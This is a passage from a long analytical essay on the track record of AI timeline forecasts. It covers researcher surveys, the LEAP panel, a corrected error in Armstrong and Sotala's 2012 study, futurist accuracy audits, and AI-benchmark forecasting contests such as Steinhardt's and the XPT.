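But this defence does not apply to the gap between 17 and 34 years, because both halves of the sample were asked about the same event, defined in the same way. The fitted curves may explain some of the gap, since the 50 per cent year for people who gave probabilities was often estimated from a curve. If so, the published date depends partly on which curve was chosen, which has nothing to do with AI.

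In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents with a first degree from Asia also expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Both groups had published in the same venues, so a difference in research knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap.

Knowing machine learning thus still leaves decades of uncertainty about the date. Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves, because the team keeps the wording the same. In 2023, even the longer of the two estimated waits for HLMI, 34 years, was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022, so researchers' expectations had moved earlier under either question format.

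### Milestones that can be checked

Researchers should be better at shorter-term forecasts. AI Impacts collected around 250 estimates for each of the 39 tasks in its 2023 survey. It counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, whether or not any laboratory chose to. Forecasts are therefore easier to prove too late than too early. A working system proves that the task is feasible, but the lack of one by the forecast date may mean only that no laboratory tried.

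Mathematics is the clearest case of researchers expecting progress too late. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reports that the survey's respondents expected AI to write a novel or story good enough for the New York Times bestseller list in about seven years, around 2030. They expected AI to produce publishable theorems, or solve a long-standing open problem, some twenty years after that. In July 2024, nine months after the survey, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached gold the following year. Olympiad problems are easier than research, but the forecast that AI would write popular fiction two decades before it did serious mathematics already looks wrong.

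Most of the other dates have yet to arrive. The researchers gave AI an even chance of imitating a particular artist's songs convincingly by about 2027. Their 2028 forecast for the payment-processing website looks reasonable so far. In May 2026, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3 hours and 6 minutes.

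Another possible check is whether later respondents kept the earlier dates. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds and 3 had earlier ones, which suggests that the 2016 respondents were too optimistic, but the method pushes the count in that direction. A gamma curve starts at the moment of the survey, so it always puts the milestone in the future, and AI Impacts kept all the old tasks on the list even if AI could already do them. If researchers in 2016 had predicted 2021 for a task and AI had learned to do it that year, the 2023 survey would still have produced a date after 2023, and the correct forecast would have counted as one that moved later.

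Between 2022 and 2023, forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 repeated tasks and later for 11. The average change was one year, compared with 13 for HLMI. Part of the difference arises because the same proportional change takes more years off a longer wait. If a researcher decides that progress will be a third faster, every expected wait shortens by a quarter, which takes two years off an eight-year wait and about nine off a 37-year wait.

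### A panel that answers again

The AI Impacts surveys draw a new sample in each round, but the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people each time, so changes in its results can show that people have changed their minds. Its experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. Many of the questions are about the next few years, so the Forecasting Research Institute can eventually score the answers.

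Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between the forecasts of computer scientists and those of the other experts. If research knowledge strongly shaped forecasts, the computer scientists' forecasts should have differed. But the forecasts could also be similar because economists who follow AI hear about the same results, and because the panel gives everyone background information with each question. The similarity doesn't show that either group is right.

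Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of LEAP's forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10 per cent. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

Experts also disagree widely among themselves. Sarma and colleagues cite the panel's forecasts of whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or higher, and another quarter at 30 per cent or lower. An expert's profession is therefore a weak predictor of her forecast, even though experts as a whole differ from the public.

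### The dispute over "rapid" progress

One LEAP result caused an argument in 2025. *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the average expert gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance and slow progress a 28 per cent chance. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer without help. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society.

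A reader objected that this misreported the answers. The question had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best description of events. The institute corrected its wording.

The two quantities can be very different. The share a panellist should expect is an average over the ways the future could go:

Expected share = sum over possible futures of (probability of that future × share of the panel that would call it "rapid")

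The published average does not show how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, because panellists with different views could give the same answer. A panellist who sees a 23 per cent chance of progress so fast that everyone would call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to, would answer 23 per cent. So would a panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid anyway.

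Such a question relies on the panel because somebody has to decide whether a loosely described future has arrived, and the panel is a convenient judge. The institute used the panel as judge again when it asked about AGI in 2026, but this time it asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. That is a definite event, so a forecaster can give it a probability.

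### LEAP's forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers to that question from a survey round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

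The median expert put the chance that a majority would agree on this before 2100 at 80 per cent and, if they did, expected it to happen in 2050. The median superforecaster also gave 80 per cent and named 2047. The experts' date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Without that condition, the chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. For the overall chance to reach 50 per cent, the conditional chance must reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent. The experts' conditional chance was 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so a straight line between those points gives about 2057. This date is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

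The result is also odd compared with the AI Impacts survey. HLMI is the harder milestone, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be better and cheaper at everything. Yet the conference authors put it at 2042, while LEAP's experts put the easier milestone at 2050 or later, even though they answered more than a year afterwards and had seen much more progress. LEAP does require a commercial product and the agreement of a majority, which would add some delay. The surveys also asked different people, but LEAP's computer scientists had answered much like its other experts in 2025, so the share of researchers in each sample is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

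Forecast dates are much earlier under a looser definition of AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey by the news outlet Cybernews of 103 people who had published on AI. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 per cent said AGI already exists, and another 44 per cent expected it within five years. The sample is small, and those who chose to answer may not be typical.

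LEAP also asked its experts about METR's time horizons, where forecasts can be checked sooner. When the round opened, the best system could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with 80 per cent reliability. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos, 18 minutes short of the experts' median forecast for the end of the year.

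The experts' longer-term forecast is hard to reconcile with their shorter-term one. They expected growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, about 1.2 doublings, to take some eight months. Growth from 3.4 to 8 hours is also about 1.2 doublings, but the median expert did not expect 8 hours until 2030, three to four years later. Superforecasters said 2028, and the public said 2037. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or doubted that METR could measure such long tasks. They may also have answered each question without checking whether their answers were consistent, as people often do in surveys.

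The panel's advantage over a fresh sample is clearest in a question repeated after nine months, about how important AI will be by 2040. Panellists used a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose almost twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, which brought it close to the experts'. The public's average barely changed. Overall, 74 per cent of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

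### What direct knowledge is worth

Sarma and colleagues defend surveys of researchers as a way to capture the beliefs of people with direct knowledge of technical progress and its obstacles. Grace and colleagues similarly argue that researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess, because they know the technology and have watched it develop, and add that averaging may cancel many individual errors.

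If a question's format leads most respondents to give later dates, a larger sample will produce the same late estimate with more precision. Grace and colleagues treat these framing effects and the wide disagreement among respondents as evidence against the accuracy of their own results. They also caution that AI researchers may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. They recommend combining the survey with other methods, such as extrapolating trends and consulting professional forecasters.

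The defence is strongest for questions close to a researcher's own work, such as which obstacles remain in her area. It is weaker for the arrival date of HLMI, which also depends on investment, regulation, the supply of chips, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The 2023 respondents were divided on that last point. The median respondent saw about an even chance that the argument that AI could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years was broadly correct.

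For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and others from universities. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth, though the size of the difference is uncertain with so few interviews. AI Impacts probably undercounts company researchers, so its pooled dates may be later than a fuller sample would give. Company staff may be less sceptical because they have seen unreleased systems, or because people who expect explosive growth are more likely to take jobs at those companies.

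## How past predictions about AI have been checked

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, so some of their dates have already passed. A record of those predictions should show whether AI researchers forecast better than other people. In the best-known study of such a record, two researchers concluded that there was no such advantage, but they had misread a column in their spreadsheet.

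### A collection of old predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year. For a range he took the midpoint, and for probabilities he took the year given a 50 per cent chance. If someone had dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

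This made the dates comparable, but it hid differences in what people meant. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) gives examples from interviews with two AI researchers. Pei Wang had in mind a system that processes information on the same principles as people, though not necessarily with the same abilities. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when machines could do around 80 per cent of human jobs.

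The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 of the predictions to experts and 33 to non-experts, such as journalists and amateurs. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 13 (39 per cent) of the non-expert predictions. The rest of the two distributions also looked similar. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing to estimates of AI timelines.

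That conclusion would have been too strong for samples this small even if the labels had been right. The margin of error on the five-point gap is about plus or minus 20 points, so the data could not rule out a substantial difference. Armstrong and Sotala also admitted that experts could be more accurate even if both groups tended to name similar dates. AI Impacts points out that laypeople may get their dates from experts, in which case the two groups would agree no matter how much the experts knew.

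Armstrong and Sotala found the same pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed, and took it as a warning about newer ones. But a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date fell before then. A 1970 prediction that AI was 80 years away could not have failed yet, so the failed predictions were bound to be ones with short timelines.

### The misread column

In May 2016, Katja Grace pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. Eight columns recorded how each person had reached the prediction, for example through a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken "expert authority" to mean that the person was an expert. That label applies to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same numbers they had reported for experts and non-experts.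 Sotala thought this was what had happened, and both he and Armstrong agreed that the finding rested on an error.

The label "expert" seems to cover experts who gave a date without explaining it and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An expert who gave reasons therefore ended up among the "non-experts". Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appear in both groups because they gave reasons for some predictions but not others. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter counted as non-experts, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert.

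Grace did not have time to reclassify everyone. She saw about 10 entries that were obviously doubtful and another 30 that were doubtful for other reasons. Putting people in the wrong group shrinks any real difference between the groups. Suppose that a share *a* of the supposed experts were really non-experts, and a share *b* of the supposed non-experts were really experts. Then:

Observed difference = true difference × (1 − *a* − *b*)

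If five people in each group were misclassified (*a* = 5/62 and *b* = 5/33), a true difference of 20 percentage points would appear as about 15. If all 40 doubtful entries were misclassified, 20 in each group, it would appear as little more than one point. The original result therefore provides very little evidence about whether experts and non-experts predict alike.

The comparison does show that predicted dates based on unexplained expert judgement resemble the other dates. Grace was not surprised, because whether people mention their reasons on a given occasion is fairly random. Kurzweil, for instance, gives nearly the same date whether or not he mentions trends in computer hardware.

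Other parts of the 2012 paper do not depend on the labels, including its test of the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument also still holds. Research on expertise suggests that people judge well when they do similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Nobody who predicts human-level AI gets that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala add that people are fairly good at estimating how long hard work will take, but not at predicting when someone will have a new idea. In many of the predictions, the forecaster assumed that AI would follow once computers were fast enough, without showing that no new ideas were needed.

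### Four groups in place of two

Armstrong supplied a new analysis for Grace's correction. It separates researchers who work on general AI from other AI researchers, and both from futurists and everyone else.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| General-AI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
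| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

General-AI researchers were about as optimistic as futurists and much more optimistic than other AI researchers. People outside these three groups were the most pessimistic, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that experts and non-experts make similar predictions.

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". He gave only percentages, but the smallest groups that could produce them have 13, 15, 22 and 8 predictions, in the order of the table. These sizes also reproduce the percentages in the bottom row. If they are the true sizes, the 13 per cent for "others" is a single prediction, and the contrast between the two kinds of AI researcher is 7 predictions out of 13 against 6 out of 22. If those two groups had the same tendencies, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in nine.

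Who makes predictions and which ones get published can also skew the record. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to make a career of it, and AI Impacts guessed that this moves the group's median date about two decades earlier. Predictions of near dates are also more likely to be published, which AI Impacts thought made public statements more optimistic than survey answers by less than a decade. Both figures are rough, but together these effects could explain why general-AI researchers gave earlier dates than their colleagues, even if both groups knew the same things.

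We also can't tell who was right from how optimistic they were. Someone who said in 2010 that AI was 10 to 25 years away was predicting a date between 2020 and 2035, and that period is not over. The pooled forecasts in surveys of AI researchers have since moved towards the optimists' dates, but these forecasts are still opinions.

### How the claim outlived its correction

In June 2015, AI Impacts warned readers that errors in the underlying analysis had put in doubt the finding that expert forecasts of AI were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Grace published the details almost a year later. In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues still quote the finding as evidence that AI forecasts have a poor record, and the passage does not mention the correction.

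The RAND team could not have found the problem by checking references, because the original paper does contain those words. The claim appears in a 2012 conference volume, a 2014 journal article and a 2015 book, while the correction is a page on the AI Impacts website. Sarma and colleagues cite a different page from that website, on the optimism of experts.

Peer review had not caught the mistake either. The journal received the article by Armstrong and colleagues on 28 March 2013 and accepted it on 25 April, according to its publication record. The error was in how Armstrong and Sotala had read their spreadsheet, so a reviewer would have had to open the file to see it. Grace no longer remembered exactly how she found it, but she had looked through the data fairly thoroughly while using them for a lot of other work. She could do that only because Armstrong and Sotala had made the data public.

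The original claim was also easy to repeat because it fits in one sentence and agrees with Tetlock's well-known results on political experts. Its replacement is a table of four small groups, which doesn't lead to a simple conclusion.

Sarma and colleagues also repeat the paper's other finding, that people tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away "regardless of when asked". They acknowledge that the dataset was limited, but in an appendix they attribute the finding to early surveys of experts. In fact, the data were mostly statements collected from the literature. This finding held up better in the correction, where Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "others". AI Impacts called the evidence for this tendency weak and saw little sign that bias caused it.

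The RAND team notes that the 2023 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence, 2047, was again about two decades away, and asks whether the old habit of predicting advanced AI at that distance has continued. Earlier rounds of the survey suggest it has not, since the pooled date was 45 years away in 2016 and about 37 years away in 2022.

### Five famous predictions

The journal article *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeats the faulty comparison, but it mainly examines five influential predictions in detail. It covers how each person reached their prediction and how it turned out.

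Several of the five predictions came from arguments with no date or test attached, so Armstrong and colleagues first had to extract a claim that events could contradict. Their example is the philosopher J. R. Lucas's argument that AI is impossible because a formal system cannot recognise the truth of certain statements about itself. No experiment could test that directly, but the intuition behind it suggests that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI, a claim that could prove false.

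| Prediction | How the person reached it | Verdict in the 2014 article |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955: a small group of scientists could make significant progress towards AI in one summer | Judgement of leading researchers | Wildly inaccurate, but the most credible estimate at the time |
| Hubert Dreyfus, 1960s: the AI research of his day would run into serious obstacles | Philosophical argument, an outsider's judgement and comparison with similar cases | Very prescient |
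| John Searle, 1980: running a program is not enough for understanding | A thought experiment, the "Chinese Room" | Yields some predictions, mostly criticisms of the AI work of his time |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999: dated predictions about computers and their uses | Hardware trends, a model of accelerating change and his own expertise | Surprisingly good, though he scored himself very inaccurately |
| Stephen Omohundro, 2008: advanced AI systems of almost any design will show certain dangerous behaviours | Theoretical argument about systems that pursue goals | Better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must |

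Dreyfus, a philosopher openly hostile to AI research, was right about the field's difficulties, while the Dartmouth researchers were badly wrong, even though they deserved more trust by any reasonable standard of the time. *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong's post on Dreyfus, classifies Dreyfus's argument partly as non-expert judgement. Armstrong and colleagues think that AI research might have gone better if Dreyfus had been less antagonistic and the researchers had listened to him.

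Expert opinion was less uniform than this contrast implies. Sarma and colleagues note that the early optimism came mostly from a few prominent people and that others were much more cautious. Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, was one of the cautious ones. Dreyfus's claim was also easier to get right. Ambitious research programmes often take longer than planned, so a sceptic can be correct about the delay without understanding its cause.

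When Armstrong shared the article on LessWrong, a reader objected that the cases had been chosen with hindsight. The reader argued that Dreyfus is worth studying because he was partly right, and that nobody writes about the outsiders who were wrong. Another reader replied that the Dartmouth proposal is famous too, despite being very wrong. Failures can therefore become famous, but that does not make the sample representative. The Dartmouth example may even strengthen the objection, since a famous mistake by experts and a famous success by an outsider are exactly the cases someone would choose with hindsight.

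The article by Armstrong and colleagues draws general lessons, including that experts are overconfident and that models beat unaided judgement. Its five hand-picked cases can't establish either lesson. The older research on expertise that it cites supports both better, but little of that research concerns AI.

### Kurzweil's scores

Kurzweil's predictions can be checked more systematically because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* gives dates for many of them. Armstrong had volunteers assess the predictions for 2009, and they found roughly as many right as wrong. He considered this record good for forecasts made ten years ahead.

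He later repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that these did considerably worse, with more than half of them strongly wrong. The forecaster, the book and the general method were the same, so the longer time span seems the most likely cause, although the 2019 predictions may also have been bolder. Luu notes in a review of futurists' records that Kurzweil has claimed 86 per cent accuracy. The gap between that figure and the volunteers' ratings is a good reason to have people other than the forecaster assess predictions.

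### Wider audits of technology forecasts

In a 2012 study for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, an analysis firm, examined whether past technology forecasts could be evaluated systematically. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), she found that a forecast's time horizon and method mattered more than most of its other features. Methods that extend quantitative trends predicted the timing of events better than opinion did.

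Kurzweil relied heavily on trends in computing power, yet much of what he predicted for 2019 was wrong. A forecaster can use a hardware trend to predict when a computer will reach a certain speed, but not what people will do with it.

Mullins also warned against forecasts without dates, measurable quantities or events that someone could check. *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), by the programmer Dan Luu, reviews the records of well-known futurists and other commentators and notes what each seemed to have relied on. He could not score some of them because their predictions were too vague. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku a score of 3 per cent. He thought Kaku expected quantum physics, computers and biotechnology to solve almost everything, and assumed exponential progress in all three.

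Luu gave Steve Yegge, a software engineer who had worked at Amazon and Google, a score of 50 per cent and considered his general picture of the future quite accurate. Luu attributed this to Yegge's deep knowledge of the field and to information available to people inside those companies. The former leaders of Microsoft, including Bill Gates and Nathan Myhrvold, had similar advantages. Luu found them uncannily good at seeing which technologies would matter, but the dates they predicted were too imprecise to score.

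The economist Bryan Caplan, who had no such technical background, got the highest score, 100 per cent. He mostly made very conservative predictions and took the other side of other people's bad bets. Someone who makes ten predictions, each 95 per cent likely, will get all ten right about 60 per cent of the time, so a perfect record of this kind shows good judgement about which bets to accept but not much foresight about technology.

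The same difficulty has led to disagreement over what the scores mean. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, looked at predictions by three science fiction writers, often made more than fifty years ahead. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half of theirs right and Robert Heinlein about 35 per cent. Karnofsky thought this record looked "fine", given how detailed and unobvious many of the predictions were, but admitted that he had no clear numerical standard for fine or bad. Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, summarises Luu's opposing view that the record of futurists is quite bad and should lower confidence in current attempts to plan for the distant future.

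A 50 per cent score doesn't show whether futurists had any skill at prediction without an estimate of how many of the predictions would have come true anyway. Getting half of them right is remarkable if a typical prediction had a one in ten chance of coming true, but no better than chance if it had an even one. A Brier score would help, but it requires probabilities, which most futurists never gave.

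Luu's review offers some support for the idea that technical knowledge helps, provided it is knowledge of the subject being predicted. Kaku is an accomplished physicist, but he was predicting computers and biotechnology. Armstrong and Sotala likewise expected eminent people to do no better than anyone else outside their own field. But Luu both scored the predictions and judged what each person had relied on, so knowing who had done well could have influenced his explanation of why. His strongest examples of technical knowledge, the Microsoft leaders, were also good at predicting what would matter but vague about dates. Mullins found that forecasts based on opinion were worse on timing than those based on trends, and timing is what an AI timeline is supposed to provide.

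## How experts and other forecasters scored on AI questions

Forecasting contests fix the question, the date and the scoring rule in advance, which avoids the vagueness of many futurists' predictions. Researchers have run several on AI since 2021. In the largest, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI progress that occurred, but it is hard to tell whether they knew more or were simply more optimistic.

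### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest to forecast the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks. His research group had created one of them, MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Another was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. The third tested whether systems could recognise actions in videos, and the fourth tested whether they could classify images altered to fool them.

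Steinhardt recruited 60 to 70 forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. They gave probability distributions for 30 June in each of the next four years. The prizes were small, about $20 per person for each question.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
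| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores were both above the forecasters' 90 per cent intervals. On MATH, AI had almost reached the 52 per cent that they expected for 2025. But progress on altered images was slower than they expected.

The MATH result also shows how much a score can depend on timing. The record stood at about 7 per cent until Google announced its model Minerva on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had announced it a day later, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high. Still, the forecasters could have given a wider range to allow for such a jump, but they left almost no room for one.

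Better-paid forecasters did not foresee the result either. Steinhardt had paid the Samotsvety group about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026. The 50.3 per cent that AI reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of their distribution for 2026. Eli Lifland, who later co-authored the AI 2027 timelines model, also entered the contest and called his own MATH prediction "quite poor".

Steinhardt, who had helped to create the MATH benchmark, was surprised in 2021 that the forecasters expected scores above 50 per cent by 2025, because he had expected slower progress. He suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have forecast even less accurately than he did. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. His suspicion about researchers can't be checked, because they hadn't recorded any forecasts.

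In July 2022, he registered his own probabilities for June 2023. The best scores were 69.6 per cent on MATH and 86.4 per cent on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same day were similar but slightly higher, and by his reckoning they did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU, although they had an extra month of information.

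Reading two recent preprints would have reduced the MMLU error. Hypermind's median forecast for a year ahead was 72.5 per cent when Steinhardt made his forecast. He pointed out at the time that combining the methods behind Minerva with those in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper on model size and data would already give about 74.2 per cent. Anyone who had read both papers had reason to think the crowd's forecast was below what existing methods could achieve. This is one case, but it is unusually direct evidence that technical reading can improve a forecast.

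Steinhardt had also listed the improvements he expected on MATH, such as better prompts and further training on mathematical text. He could easily imagine a gain of 14 percentage points, and the actual gain was a little under 20. He had forgotten that bigger models usually also train on more data.

His knowledge of the field was much the same in both years, but in 2022 he wrote down numbers and worked through possible causes. He thinks that effort partly explains why experts make poor guesses in conversation but better forecasts in contests, though two benchmarks are too few to confirm this.

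Some specialists also have information that isn't public. One contestant reported skipping the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. If others who knew the score had answered, their accuracy would have seemed to come from expertise rather than inside information.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. It covered threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts). *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the experts as typically working on these threats in universities, research laboratories or think tanks.

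Participants first made their own forecasts, then joined groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers then merged the groups and asked everyone to forecast again. Each team also wrote a rationale summarising its arguments. The institute offered prizes for persuasive rationales and for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For events too distant to check, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the forecasts of other skilled forecasters.

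By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the level of the bottom 3 per cent.

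Two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, beat the typical participant. Both benefited from the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant's. It may have beaten assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

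The groups' equal scores did not extend to AI questions. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes of the four AI questions that the Forecasting Research Institute highlights. QuALITY tests whether a system can answer questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
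| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad question, the experts scored better than the superforecasters, but both groups scored far worse than someone who knew nothing and answered 50 per cent. The experts' 8.6 per cent gets a Brier score of (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84, where lower is better, and the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent gets 0.95. Their logarithmic scores are 2.45 and 3.77 respectively. An answer of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25 and 0.69 under the two rules. The logarithmic rule separates the two groups more clearly because it depends on the ratio of their probabilities, and the experts' probability was nearly four times as high.

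### Knowledge, optimism and luck

The experts' lead on AI looks overwhelming if the four questions count as separate tests. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each outcome, and multiplying the results, gives:

(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65

If the four results are treated as independent, the outcomes were thus 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But they were not independent, because all of them depended on how quickly language models improved between 2022 and 2025. If that one fact had decided all four, the evidence would be about as strong as that from a single question, or roughly 3 to 1. The true figure lies somewhere between 3 and 65, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how closely the questions were linked.

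Even a real lead by the experts could come from optimism. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the tournament's AI experts generally expected faster progress than other participants and thought very large economic growth more likely. When progress is fast, people who habitually give high forecasts will outscore people who habitually give low ones, regardless of what either group knows.

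The climate questions support this explanation. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, which may partly explain why the two groups scored about the same overall.

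There is also some evidence that AI experts' knowledge helped them. In the superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH, made around the time Minerva came out, the 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55 per cent. The AI experts' forecasts were much higher, possibly because some of them had already seen the Minerva result. The superforecasters later raised theirs, and one participant cited the poor results of Steinhardt's first contest as a warning against underestimating progress. Knowing about a new result early can give forecasters an advantage, but only until everyone else hears about it.

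The superforecasters' remaining caution may have come partly from the sources they trusted. According to Hadshar, the teams' arguments for later dates included the poor record of AI forecasts, with Kurzweil's mistakes as an example, and a supposed bias towards optimism on Metaculus. Yet Metaculus was the most accurate source in Steinhardt's 2023 comparison. The argument from old predictions also had a weak basis, since the best-known study of them had misread its own data.

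Only nine AI specialists in the tournament gave a date for advanced AI, and only five estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. With so few people, replacing one or two could have noticeably changed the group's forecast.

The next large set of questions will settle in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the AI experts gave 9 per cent. If he does, their logarithmic scores will be 4.6 and 2.4 respectively (lower is better). If he doesn't, the scores will be 0.01 and 0.09, so the superforecasters will gain very little from being right.

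Past accuracy has not shown whose long-term views to trust either. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' scores on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

Forecasters who follow AI closely did better on questions about a single year. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, invited readers to forecast what would happen in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through.

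Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, found that 73 per cent claimed professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents already expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Unlike the experts in the 2022 tournament, they were forecasting only a year ahead.

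| Question | Latest value when the survey ran | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%; 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, from professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
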